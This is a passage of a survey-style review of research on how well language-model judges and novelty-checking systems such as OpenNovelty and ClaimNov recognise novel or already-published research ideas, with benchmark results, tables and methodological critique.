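RINoBench's results are good evidence that the tested models can't predict how a group of reviewers will rate an idea's novelty from a summary and a list of related papers. Noise in the reviewers' scores is unlikely to be the only reason the models failed, because Schopf and Färber had already removed the papers whose reviewers disagreed most. A novelty score of 3 or 4 from one of these models is therefore a poor basis for deciding which ideas to pursue. The best current models are newer than those tested and may do better.

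The results are much weaker evidence about whether models can recognise an already published idea. The reviewers never used the five-point scale the models had to apply. Schopf and Färber averaged the reviewers' scores for both kinds of novelty and significance, divided the averages into five bands, and described the lowest band as ideas whose aspects "already exist in prior work". A paper could fall in that band because its reviewers thought it was a trivial combination of known methods, even if nobody had published that combination. A model that followed the written scale would correctly give such a paper a 3, and the benchmark would count this as an error.

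The reviewers also had more information than the models. They read the whole paper, including the experiments, and could compare it with anything they knew, while the models saw only a summary of the paper and abstracts of works it cited. If a reviewer's objection relied on a work the paper hadn't cited, Schopf and Färber generally excluded the idea, because nothing in the supplied material supported the objection. This was fair to the models, but it removed many of the cases in which a reviewer had found earlier work that the authors had missed or left out. Those cases matter most to someone asking whether an idea has already been done.

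A high score also wouldn't show that a model can tell whether an idea has already been done, because RAG-Novelty came close to the reviewers' scores without using the earlier papers. To count the models' answers on the 15 "not novel" ideas as false "new" verdicts, somebody would first have to find, for each one, an earlier paper that contains the idea.

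## How wording and authorship change the verdict

A language model can give opposite verdicts on the same two ideas depending on the wording of the request. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting a prompt's statement about reviewers changed GPT-5.4's answer on more than half of the pairs in which a person had written one idea and a language model the other. The same edit changed a much smaller share of its answers on pairs of human ideas.

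### Labels from written reviews

ICLR no longer publishes the novelty scores that RINoBench relied on, so Sternlicht and colleagues used the written reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions. They had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out passages in which a reviewer called the contribution original or unoriginal. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model on 47.

A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and ICLR had accepted it with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. A paper counted as less novel if most reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, and ICLR had rejected it with ratings in the bottom tenth. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones.

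Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 154 more ideas, each from only the name of a research area, such as "generative models", without access to the literature. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each of these ideas was less novel than the human paper they paired it with. The judges therefore evaluated an all-human set of novel and less novel papers, and a mixed set of novel papers and machine-written ideas. Every idea took the form of an abstract without experimental results.

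The six judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. Their training data ended before the submission deadline. They worked in two formats:

- **Single ideas.** The judge decides whether one idea is novel enough for a leading AI conference. It answers three times, and the majority wins.
- **Pairs.** The judge decides which of two ideas is more novel. It answers six times, three in each order, because models can favour an idea for its position. A three-all split is a tie, and the main results count ties as wrong.

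Sternlicht and colleagues tested every judge in a standard set-up, then changed one thing at a time. In the standard set-up, Opus 4.6 was the best judge of single ideas, with a macro-F1 of 80.5 out of 100 on the all-human set and 88.9 on the mixed set. GPT-5.4 scored 66.6 and 70.5.

These scores are far above the 17 or so that the best models scored on RINoBench, but the task was much easier. The judges had two possible answers instead of five, and the papers came from opposite extremes. The extremes also differed in overall quality, so a judge might have scored well just by telling strong papers from weak ones, as RAG-Novelty may have done in Liu and Zhai's test.

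### One statement about reviewers

The standard prompt asks the judge to act as a senior conference reviewer. It defines novelty and warns against crediting haphazard combinations of known methods. Sternlicht and colleagues also tried three much shorter prompts for pairs:

- **Novel or not:** reviewers at a top AI conference judged one of these ideas novel and the other not; which did they judge novel?
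- **No reviewers:** which of these ideas is novel?
- **More novel:** reviewers at a top AI conference judged one of these ideas more novel than the other; which was it?

The table shows the percentage of mixed-set pairs in which each judge chose the human idea. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Judge | Standard | Novel or not | No reviewers | More novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6 | 60.4 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
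| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.0 | 92.2 | 58.4 | 60.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4 | 100.0 | 72.7 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.0 | 79.2 | 56.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 81.8 | 76.0 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 | 59.7 |

GPT-5.4 chose the human idea in 144 of the 154 pairs when the prompt said that reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not. Without that statement, it chose the human idea in 63 pairs and the machine-written idea in 76, and the other 15 were ties. The share of pairs in which it chose the human idea fell by 52.6 percentage points.

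Wrong labels cannot explain this change. One prompt gave 144 answers that matched the labels and another gave 63, so the answers must differ on at least 81 pairs, whether or not the labels are correct. They differed on 86 pairs, or 55.8%. Sternlicht and colleagues argue that two different verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

That argument is slightly too strong for these two prompts, because they ask different questions. A judge might reasonably consider one idea more novel but predict that reviewers would prefer the other. But "novel or not" and "more novel" both ask what reviewers thought, and if reviewers judged only one idea novel, they must also have judged it more novel. It is therefore hard to see a good reason why GPT-5.4 did 33.8 points worse with "more novel".

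Opus 4.6's perfect score with "novel or not" probably doesn't show perfect judgement either. On the all-human set, the six judges averaged 80% accuracy with that prompt and 81% with the standard one. On the mixed set, their average rose from 68% with the standard prompt to 85% with "novel or not". Mentioning conference reviewers may have led the judges to look for the idea that somebody had really submitted to a conference. Writing style alone doesn't explain the gain, because every judge still improved on the mixed set after Sternlicht and colleagues had rewritten all the ideas in one format. But the machine-written ideas could still have been recognisably generic.

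### Strict and lenient judges

Removing the warnings about trivial combinations from the prompt for single ideas raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 on the all-human set from 66.6 to 76.6 but lowered Opus 4.6's from 80.5 to 73.9.

The likely reason is that GPT-5.4 had been too strict. Its F1 scores for the two classes imply that it accepted only 69 of the 154 novel papers and rejected 135 of the 145 less novel ones. Opus 4.6 accepted 128 of the novel papers and rejected 113 of the less novel ones. Looser instructions would help a judge that rejects too many papers but hurt one that already has about the right balance.

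GPT-5.4 was even stricter with the machine-written ideas, rejecting all 154 when it judged them one at a time with the standard prompt. But when it compared the same ideas with highly rated human papers and had to say which was novel, it chose the machine-written one about half the time. Its apparent bias for or against machine-written ideas therefore depends on the format and the prompt.

Developers also use judges to compare two idea generators. Sternlicht and colleagues paired ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with those from Sonnet 4.5, and ideas from GPT-5.4 with those from GPT-5.1. Nobody knew which generator's ideas were more novel, so they counted only how often a new prompt changed the verdict. The verdict changed on 13% to 56.5% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompts. Rerunning the same prompt would probably have changed some verdicts too, but they don't report how many.

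The overall winner often stayed the same across prompts even when individual verdicts changed. All three GPT judges preferred the stronger model's ideas in at least 60% of pairs under every prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much less consistent, preferring Opus 4.5's ideas to its own in 38.3% of pairs with the standard prompt and 66.9% with the "novel or not" prompt. That difference is enough to reverse a developer's conclusion about which model won.

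### More reasoning, more reading and special tools

Sternlicht and colleagues tested whether the judge does better with more time to reason or with earlier papers to read. They also tested two purpose-built novelty checkers that search the literature themselves: the Idea Novelty Checker and the checker from the AI Scientist, a system that automates research. The table gives results for single ideas in the all-human set. The counts are derived from the published F1 scores, and the cost covers all 299 papers.

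| Judge | Novel papers accepted (of 154) | Less novel papers rejected (of 145) | Macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, standard | 128 | 113 | 80.6 | $13.67 |
| Opus 4.6, less reasoning | 105 | 116 | 73.9 | $2.43 |
| Opus 4.6, with retrieval | 128 | 112 | 80.2 | $24.84 |
| AI Scientist's checker, using Opus 4.6 | 140 | 62 | 65.2 | $77.91 |
| Idea Novelty Checker, using Opus 4.6 | 143 | 40 | 56.0 | $30.11 |
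| GPT-5.4, standard | 69 | 135 | 66.6 | $15.68 |
| GPT-5.4, less reasoning | 87 | 132 | 72.6 | $4.66 |
| GPT-5.4, with retrieval | 87 | 132 | 72.6 | $19.36 |
| AI Scientist's checker, using GPT-5.4 | 28 | 136 | 48.1 | $27.41 |
| Idea Novelty Checker, using GPT-5.4 | 144 | 32 | 52.1 | $29.98 |

More reasoning helped Opus 4.6 but made GPT-5.4 worse, mainly because GPT-5.4 rejected more of the novel papers. Retrieval, which gave each judge the abstracts of five related papers, made almost no difference to Opus 4.6 but improved GPT-5.4 by six points. Reducing GPT-5.4's reasoning produced the same improvement at a quarter of the cost.

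On pairs from the mixed set, retrieval raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 63.0% to 78.6%, its largest gain, but lowered GPT-5.4's from 77.9% to 72.7%.

Both purpose-built checkers scored below every simple prompt in the table that used the same model, and the AI Scientist's checker with Opus 4.6 cost 32 times as much as the cheapest simple prompt. Some of the difference in scores probably comes from how strict the checkers are. The Idea Novelty Checker accepted more than 90% of the novel papers with either model, but also most of the less novel ones. As with RINoBench, accepting a trivial combination counts as a mistake even if nobody had published it. The simple prompts told the judge to apply the standards of a leading conference, which makes that mistake less likely.

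Sternlicht and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than the six judges, with unlimited web searches of arXiv, a repository of research papers. Its macro-F1 on the mixed set was 78, about what GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 scored with the ordinary five abstracts and 11 points below Opus 4.6's score. It cost ten times as much. They did not test GPT-5.6 Sol without the search tool, so its score doesn't show whether searching helped or hurt it.

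All the searches covered only papers from before March 2025, about six months before the submission deadline. This kept early versions of the submitted papers out of the results, but it also excluded any competing work from those months, which the reviewers could have known about. Retrieval might be more useful to someone who can search up to the present day.

### How earlier papers led GPT-5.4 astray

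On the mixed set, retrieval turned 22 of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts on single ideas into wrong ones. It must also have corrected about 25 wrong verdicts, since the number of correct ones rose from 224 to 227. Sternlicht and colleagues read ten of the 22 cases, chosen because all three answers had changed, and found errors in both directions.

GPT-5.4 sometimes dismissed a good idea because the retrieved papers contained its parts. One submission combined two mathematical tools for comparing probability distributions, and a reviewer praised the combination. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 said that the tools were known but their combination was new. After reading one paper about each tool, it called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In patent law, that is an argument for obviousness rather than anticipation. In other cases, GPT-5.4 read a single paper with a similar main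 idea and treated the rest of the submission as a minor extension.

GPT-5.4 also accepted weak ideas because none of the five retrieved papers contained the whole idea. One machine-written idea was to learn representations of taste and smell from images, language, audio and molecular structure. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 called it a broad composition of known components. With retrieval, it judged the idea novel because no paper in the list combined all of these elements. Five abstracts are far too few to support that conclusion. The prompt probably encouraged the mistake, because it defined novelty in relation to the papers provided.

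### One expert and thirty pairs

The accuracy figures for the mixed set depend on the assumption that the machine-written ideas were less novel. To check this assumption, Sternlicht and colleagues asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs without knowing who had written which idea. They focused on the pairs where it looked most doubtful. Opus 4.6 had failed to choose the human idea in 25 of the 30, including four in which GPT-5.4 had written the competing idea. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the machine-written ideas novel.

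That is good evidence that most of Opus 4.6's apparent errors were real. But it is one person's opinion, and the professor followed the same instructions as the judges, including the warning about haphazard combinations. The professor, who called one machine-written idea a "generic shallow combination", may also have recognised which ideas were machine-written.

The assumption is also much safer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, working from a single phrase, than for a stronger model with access to the literature. Sternlicht and colleagues repeated the test with competing ideas from four other models, and in several cases a judge chose the human idea less than half the time. Stronger generators did not always make judging harder, since ideas from GPT-5 lowered accuracy about as much as those from the newer GPT-5.4. The four models' ideas may have fooled the judges more often than Sonnet 4.5's did, or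 more of them may have been actually good. The professor's four pairs with GPT-5.4's ideas are too few to tell which.

### Human and machine-written research questions

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares research questions instead of whole ideas. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed each question from a paper's contributions and the gaps it identified in earlier work. The "human" questions are therefore ones that the papers' researchers pursued, but in Gemini's wording.

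Six models, including GPT-5.5, read the earlier papers behind each human question and each wrote five new questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored every question from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness, and how well it addressed a gap. They scored questions either one at a time (standalone scoring) or with the human question and a model's five questions shown together (comparative scoring). A model won if its best question scored higher than the human one.

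For non-obviousness, both judges gave GPT-5.5 the win in 27.2% of standalone comparisons and 49.1% of comparative ones. Most of the difference came from ties, which fell from 59.1% to 36.8%.

Two human experts then looked at 50 cases. Without knowing which was which, they compared the human question with the best of GPT-5.5's five. They mostly disagreed with the model judges:

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the human question | Tie |
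|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The model judges' preference is less striking than it looks, because GPT-5.5 had five chances to win. Suppose that all six questions were equally good and a judge scored them at random, without ties. The highest score would go to one of GPT-5.5's questions with probability

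$$\frac{5}{6} \approx 83\%$$

which is almost exactly Gemini's figure. Ties would lower this somewhat, so Gemini may still have had a real preference, but 82% is not good evidence of a large one. The same effect could explain part of the jump from standalone to comparative scoring, since breaking ties at random would favour the side with five entries.

The experts had only two questions to choose between, so this problem does not affect their verdicts in the same way. Expert 1 clearly preferred the human questions. Expert 2's preference, 28 cases to 19, could easily be chance. The experts agreed in 60% of cases, but they would have agreed in 49% by chance because both tended to prefer the human question. Their Cohen's kappa was about 0.21. The two model judges had a kappa of about 0.09 with each other and between 0.03 and 0.06 with the experts. So even apart from their overall leanings, the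 model judges' verdicts were almost no help in predicting which questions an expert would prefer. Fifty cases are too few to estimate these figures precisely.

### Narrow questions

The experts said many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and too closely tied to the papers it had read. One case started from the paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The human asked how to build tree search into language model training so that models get feedback on each reasoning step. GPT-5.5 asked how to modify AlphaZero to play well under a particular shogi rule. Both experts preferred the human's question, but both model judges preferred GPT-5.5's.

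The comparison was unfair to GPT-5.5, though, because it was instructed not to introduce themes from outside the papers provided, while the human researchers could draw on everything they knew. GPT-5.5 had no reason to mention language models when given a paper about board games.

Sinhahajari and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro instructions without that rule or the requirements that questions be specific and answerable. By Gemini's own scores as a judge, its least narrow questions were then, on average, no more tied to their sources than the human ones. The experts still preferred the human questions, in 62% and 56% of 50 cases. The model judges preferred the machine-written ones in 50% and 40%, and DeepSeek was almost evenly split. The stricter instructions therefore seem to explain some of the original disagreement, but GPT-5.5 wasn't in this second test, so the two sets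 of figures are not strictly comparable.

The model judges could recognise narrowness when prompted to assess it. In the original 50 cases, they judged the human question less tied to its source 82% and 90% of the time. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that narrowness is a large part of what the experts noticed and the novelty scores did not capture. The judges' verdicts on narrowness matched Expert 1's on non-obviousness in 72% and 76% of cases, but Expert 2's in only 46% and 50%. Always choosing the human question would have matched Expert 1 in 78% of cases and Expert 2 in 56%. The conclusion about narrowness is plausible, but these figures don't show that narrowness determined which questions the experts preferred.

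RQ-Bench also provides little evidence about whether anyone has already answered a question, because the judges had to compare each question only with the papers provided and ignore everything else they knew. A question answered years earlier in a paper the judges weren't given could still have earned full marks.

### Newer judges

Neither study repeated its main comparisons with the models that came out in late 2026, but two other studies used newer judges. In *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three experts scored 72 machine-written research ideas on six qualities, including two kinds of novelty. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.57 between the experts themselves. The weakest judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. This suggests that better models agree more closely with experts. However, GPT-6 Astra had also generated all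 72 ideas, so the test couldn't show whether the judges prefer machine-written ideas to human ones.

How an idea was presented still affected these newer judges. Liu and colleagues had a model expand short descriptions of ideas into detailed plans without changing the core idea. Scores for novelty relative to the literature rose by about two to three points out of 100, whether the judge was GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. When GPT-6 Astra generated the ideas, the best system in the study led its closest competitor by only 1.4 points with one judge and 2.1 with the other, so longer descriptions could produce a lead of that size. Some of the increase may have had other causes, since the model could do further research while expanding an idea and the judges received newly retrieved papers.

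*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closer to testing whether somebody had already done the work. Six models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers about language processing. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then used the same search tool to label each experiment as equivalent to existing work, a close variant of it, or distinct. Kanke counted an experiment as new only if neither judge found close earlier work. Most experiments that also appeared on models' lists of obvious follow-ups still counted as new. That is believable because the source papers were at most about two months old, so few researchers had had time to publish follow-ups. But no person checked the labels, so the study doesn't show how often the judges missed earlier work.

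## Whether systems notice earlier work placed in front of them

To count the earlier work that a judge misses, someone normally has to find that work first. Liu and Zhai avoid this search by supplying the earlier work themselves. A system scores a published paper's novelty against a collection of earlier papers. Liu and Zhai then add a copy of the paper to the collection, and the system scores the paper again. The score should fall because the collection now contains everything in the paper. The test therefore doesn't need reviewers' novelty scores, which also reflect a paper's quality.

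### Three axioms

Liu and Zhai base their tests on three axioms that they expect any sound measure of novelty to satisfy for most papers:

- **Redundancy:** the score falls as the collection covers more of the paper's content.
- **Relevance:** the score rises as the collection becomes less relevant to the paper.
- **Time:** the score falls as the collection moves later in time.

Adding a copy is the simplest test of redundancy. If $s(P, C)$ is the score of paper $P$ against collection $C$, the axiom requires

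$$s(P,\, C \cup \{P\}) < s(P,\, C)$$

Liu and Zhai also tried adding a thorough paraphrase instead of a copy. In a harder test, they had a language model split each paper's title and abstract into about seven short statements and reword them. They then added each reworded statement to the abstract of a different earlier paper on a similar subject.

Suppose a measure scores a paper by its embedding distance from the nearest earlier paper, and that distance is 0.23. Adding a copy of the paper to the earlier work lowers the score to 0, and adding a paraphrase at a distance of 0.10 lowers it to 0.10. But if one statement from the paper is inserted into an earlier paper 0.30 away, that earlier paper might move only to 0.27. The nearest paper is still 0.23 away, so the score stays the same and the measure misses the statement. With a real measure of this kind, the average score fell only from 0.230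 to 0.206 even when the collection contained every statement in the paper being scored.

The scattered statements don't show that anyone had already done the work, and they wouldn't show it in patent law either. Liu and Zhai accept that a new combination of known ideas can be novel, and require only that a paper score lower when some of its parts are already known than when none are.

### Results by type of system

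Liu and Zhai took 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research, such as code generation and drug discovery. Each area had a collection of one to two thousand papers. The table shows how often the score fell after each addition.

| System | What it compares | Copy | Paraphrase | A quarter of the statements, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-paper distance | Embeddings | 100% | 99% | 66% |
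| Relative neighbour density | Embeddings | 99% | 97% | 53% |
| AutoResearchClaw's check | Shared words | 100% | 60% | 2% |
| NovaScore | Individual statements, using a language model | 73% | 49% | 43% |
| AI Scientist's check | The idea with retrieved papers, using a language model | 70% | 73% | 50% |
| RAG-Novelty | The paper with two averages, using a language model | 28% | 26% | 24% |

The two embedding measures in the table caught copies and paraphrases almost every time, without any language model reading the papers. Two other embedding methods, SemNovel and FastTextLOF, were close to chance even with exact copies.

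The AI Scientist's check did no better than chance on scattered statements, even when Liu and Zhai scattered all of them in their original wording. Its 70% success rate for copies reflects a lenient standard, because Liu and Zhai counted any fall in the probability that GPT-4o mini gave to the answer "novel" as a success. In the other 30% of cases, that probability rose after an exact copy of the paper was added to the collection. They ran this check in only three of the ten areas because of its cost.

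NovaScore's results are slightly better than they look, because Liu and Zhai counted an unchanged score as a failure. With a quarter of the statements scattered, its score fell for 43% of papers, rose for 25% and stayed the same for the rest.

RAG-Novelty barely reacted because its language model isn't given the earlier papers. It is given the new paper's title and abstract, along with the average similarity and average date of the ten papers retrieved. If those ten have an average similarity of 0.70, and an exact copy with a similarity of 1 replaces one with a similarity of 0.65, the average rises to 0.735. That could just as easily mean that the topic is a little more crowded. Using a different model made little difference, so a stronger one would probably have the same problem.

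A system can also react to earlier work for reasons other than its similarity to the idea being judged. Si, Yang and Hashimoto's idea generator ranks ideas in a tournament where a model repeatedly decides which of two papers a conference accepted. Adding a copy of a paper lowered that paper's rank in 64% to 72% of cases, but adding an unrelated paper lowered it in 66% to 77%.

Most systems that responded to copies also responded to a change of subject. When Liu and Zhai replaced the collection with papers from a distant field, the AI Scientist's score rose 89% of the time. When they removed only the works the paper cited, the AI Scientist's score rose 64% of the time and nearest-paper distance rose 59% of the time. The smaller change is closer to what a novelty checker needs to detect, because a few closely related papers usually determine whether an idea is new.

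No system reliably scored a paper lower against later papers than against the newest earlier ones. This result is weaker evidence of failure, because an equally large set of later papers doesn't necessarily cover more of the paper's content. The later set also typically ended only about eight months after the paper.

### A falling score is not a verdict

Somebody checking an idea has only one collection and one score, so they can't see whether the score has fallen. They need a cut-off below which an idea counts as old. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tried to find one that would separate heavily reworded copies of papers from new ideas. They calculated

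$$J = \text{share of copies rejected} - \text{share of new ideas rejected}$$

which is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for a useless one. A cut-off on similarity to the nearest paper in an ordinary embedding achieved only 0.21, and one based on matching words achieved 0.57. Embeddings are therefore a cheap way to find near-duplicates, but somebody still has to read the papers to decide whether a reworded idea is the same.

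### How OpenNovelty works

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, describe a system that judges each contribution of a paper separately and must quote evidence before calling one old. It works in four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the paper, describes its main task and lists one to three contributions that the paper claims. It writes three differently worded search queries for the task and for each contribution.
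2. An academic search engine called Wispaper runs the queries. The system discards weak matches, later papers and the paper itself, then keeps up to 50 results for the task and ten for each contribution. For one paper on training AI agents, this reduced 2,328 results to 73.
3. The model sorts the papers about the main task by topic. It then compares the full text of the new paper with the full text of each paper found for a contribution, one at a time. For each contribution, it decides whether the earlier paper can refute its novelty, cannot refute it, or has an unclear relationship to it. To answer "can refute", it must quote matching passages from both papers.
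4. A program puts the results into a fixed template, without using a language model.

Before the report is final, another program checks that the quoted passages appear in the two papers, allowing for small differences in wording. If it can't verify any of the evidence, it changes "can refute" to "cannot refute". This removes invented quotations, but a genuine quotation may not show that the earlier paper made the same contribution. The rule also makes false "new" verdicts more likely. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they think wrongly disputing a paper's novelty harms its authors more than missing earlier work does.

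The system has produced reports on more than 500 conference submissions, but Zhang and colleagues had not yet measured how often experts agreed with the reports. They also warn that "cannot refute" means only that no retrieved paper refuted the contribution. *NoveltyScope* (2026) is a newer system that also checks its quotations against the source text, but its assessment likewise depends on what its collection covers.

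Liu and Zhai tested OpenNovelty on 50 papers in each of two areas, using GPT-5 mini and their own collections. They counted a success when its output identified the planted work:

| Added to the collection | OpenNovelty identified it |
|---|---|
| Copy | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 96–100% |
| Scattered statements | 76–78% |

There were no false alarms on 99 controls, which had nothing planted in them. OpenNovelty still marked 12% of the contributions in the controls as refuted, and some of those verdicts may have been wrong, since Liu and Zhai don't report whether they were right. With copies in the collection, the share marked as refuted rose to 98% or 99%.

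### Why separate comparisons help

When a paper's parts are spread across several earlier papers, none of them closely resembles it, so an overall similarity score barely changes. A system that searches for each contribution separately can still find all the parts. Its report also shows which contributions are old and where in the earlier papers they appear, so readers can check its findings, which they can't do with a score of 6 out of 10.

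Liu and colleagues built ClaimNov, a system that allows a more direct test of this explanation. It extracts an idea's contributions, finds similar contributions in earlier papers and grades how fully each match covers the new contribution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reads the matches and decides whether the idea as a whole has already been done. When the same model read the eight most similar abstracts instead, it caught about as many reworded copies, but it rejected 11.8% of the supposedly new ideas, compared with 1.5% when it read ClaimNov's matches.

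The final decision still has to consider an idea's contributions together. When Liu and colleagues rejected every idea whose central contribution had been established by one earlier paper, the share of supposedly new ideas rejected rose to 56.8%. Most research builds on something known, so such a strict rule rejects far too many ideas.

Splitting a paper into parts isn't enough by itself, though. NovaScore does this and still missed more than a quarter of exact copies. It used a small model, GPT-5 nano, and combined the results into one number. OpenNovelty used about half a million tokens per paper, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra computation.

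ClaimNov was also poor at identifying the right source. Liu and colleagues inserted one earlier paper's contribution into each of 100 ideas that they assumed were new. ClaimNov correctly accepted 91 of the ideas as new, but ranked the source paper first for only 25. A simple word search using the whole idea ranked it first for 74. A good checker would probably use both methods.

### Agreement with experts

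*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* introduced the Idea Novelty Checker, which selects papers for comparison more carefully. It searches for papers by keyword, by possible title and by passages that resemble the idea. It then uses embeddings to narrow the results to 100, from which GPT-4o picks the ten closest to the idea in application, purpose, mechanism and evaluation. The model then compares the idea with those ten, guided by 15 expert-labelled examples.

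On 32 test ideas, the Idea Novelty Checker's verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 with the experts' labels, compared with 0.52 for Si, Yang and Hashimoto's check and 0.05 for the AI Scientist's. All three read the same ten papers for each idea. The Idea Novelty Checker got 26 verdicts right, one more than Si, Yang and Hashimoto's check. The AI Scientist's check reached no decision on 18 ideas, which were counted as "not novel". The Idea Novelty Checker had an advantage because the same two experts had also labelled the examples.

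Choosing the right ten papers made a much larger difference. On 58 ideas that were not novel, the full system correctly rejected 52. When the model chose papers by general relevance instead of by the four aspects, the number fell to eight, although the two lists differed by only about two papers. Presumably those papers often included the one that mattered most. The test included no novel ideas, so it could not show whether the system tended to reject everything. In Sternlicht and colleagues' later test, the checker instead tended to accept ideas as novel, and it scored below plain prompts.

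Afzal and colleagues built a longer process that collects the works a paper cites, searches for others, selects the 20 closest, and extracts each one's problem, methods, results and claims of novelty. GPT-4.1 then maps the field, compares each of the paper's contributions with the most similar earlier work, and writes a short assessment. The system agreed with 75.3% of the reviewers' conclusions and matched their reasoning 86.5% of the time. Two human reviewers matched each other's reasoning 65.1% of the time.

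Most of the system's success came from its detailed instructions. With a simple prompt, GPT-4.1 agreed with 24.7% of the reviewers' conclusions. Instructions to check the authors' statements and compare each contribution separately raised this to 71.5%. Mapping the field made no real difference to the conclusions. The gain could be much smaller on papers that Afzal and colleagues had not used to develop the instructions. In a separate comparison, three doctoral students preferred the system's assessment to a human reviewer's 36% of the time and rated the two equal 41% of the time.

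The system also relied heavily on the authors' own citations. Without them, its keyword search found only about a third of the full system's top ten papers. This reliance is a serious weakness if the authors have overlooked the paper that contains their idea.

### Earlier papers that reviewers named

Planted text comes from the paper under test, so it may be much easier to match than an earlier paper that another team wrote independently. To test real cases, Liu and Zhai searched the reviews of 8,294 ICLR submissions for comments that disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. They found 197 pairs in which the earlier work was in their collections. For each pair, they checked whether the submission scored lower with that work in the collection than without it.

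| System | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-paper distance | 50 | 147 | 0 |
| Relative neighbour density | 67 | 126 | 4 |
| NovaScore | 47 | 103 | 47 |

Nearest-paper distance changes only if the named work is closer than every other paper, and it was typically the eighth closest. A measure that considered the nearest 20 papers could have changed in more than half of the cases. NovaScore fell as often as it rose, as it would if its changes were random. Liu and Zhai did not run OpenNovelty or the AI Scientist's check on these pairs.

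Some of the pairs were probably not real disputes. A language model checked 50 and judged that 86% were real disputes and named the right paper. Liu and colleagues collected cases from ICLR reviews in a similar way and had people check 100 of them. Only 40 met both conditions.

Liu and colleagues also tested newer systems on 160 of these cases, placing each named paper among up to 19 others. A simplified version of OpenNovelty named the right paper in 17% of cases and ClaimNov in 21%. Picking the paper with the most similar embedding was right in 37%. Si, Yang and Hashimoto's check reached 47%, but only by rejecting about 80% of the submissions. Even allowing for bad labels, these figures are far below OpenNovelty's results with planted text.

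### Newer models and natural repeats

Older models, such as GPT-4o mini in the AI Scientist's check, may have caused some of the failures in Liu and Zhai's tests, so Liu and colleagues ran several checks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had the model disguise 95 recent papers as new proposals, each in four ways. In the most thorough version, the model started from a different problem, changed the order and removed method names. They also removed the original papers from the collections to see whether the checks would stop rejecting the proposals.

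The second set contained 400 machine-written ideas. For each idea, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that no earlier paper had established any of its contributions, but that a later paper had established at least one.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Still rejected without the original | Supposedly new ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si, Yang and Hashimoto's | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist's | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
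| Simplified OpenNovelty | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
| Chain-of-Ideas | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

With a newer model, the AI Scientist's check caught every disguised paper, but it also rejected half of the supposedly new ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto's check rejected nearly everything, whether or not the original paper was present. Chain-of-Ideas, which tests whether an idea is nearly identical to a retrieved paper, did about as well as ClaimNov, so a simple overall verdict can work if the criterion is strict enough.

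The rejection rates in the last column are low even though many of those ideas were not new. People compared 45 of them with the 20 most similar earlier papers and decided that 17 had already been done. ClaimNov had rejected none of the 17, and Chain-of-Ideas had rejected two. The AI Scientist's check had rejected 11, but it had also rejected 11 of the 28 ideas that people considered new. Of nine other machine-written ideas that people judged to have been done already, a version of ClaimNov rejected one, while Sonnet 4.6, given the closest abstracts, rejected seven.

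These samples are small, and only one person judged each idea. The 17 ideas may also have been unusually hard, because Opus 4.6 had already failed to match them to earlier work. Even so, ClaimNov rejected 97% of disguised papers but only one of 26 ideas that had been repeated without deliberate copying. A high score on planted copies is therefore poor evidence that a system will recognise an idea that two groups developed independently.

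The disguise test also used collections of at most 20 papers. When Liu and colleagues enlarged 40 of these collections to about 200 papers each, ClaimNov caught 28 of the most thoroughly disguised papers, down from 35. A search of the whole literature would cover millions of papers.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from AI research, where abstracts tend to list a paper's contributions explicitly. *ScholarStack* (2026) includes a broader test of 85 cases from 12 fields, mostly outside computer science. In 45 of them, the correct answer is that no supplied paper overlaps with the new one. In the other 40, the test assumes that the new paper overlaps with works it cites, but researchers cite papers for many other reasons. Mathematics would be especially hard for OpenNovelty because extracting text from a PDF often garbles the equations, and the system can't determine whether two formulas are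 equivalent.

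## Machine-written research that repeated earlier papers

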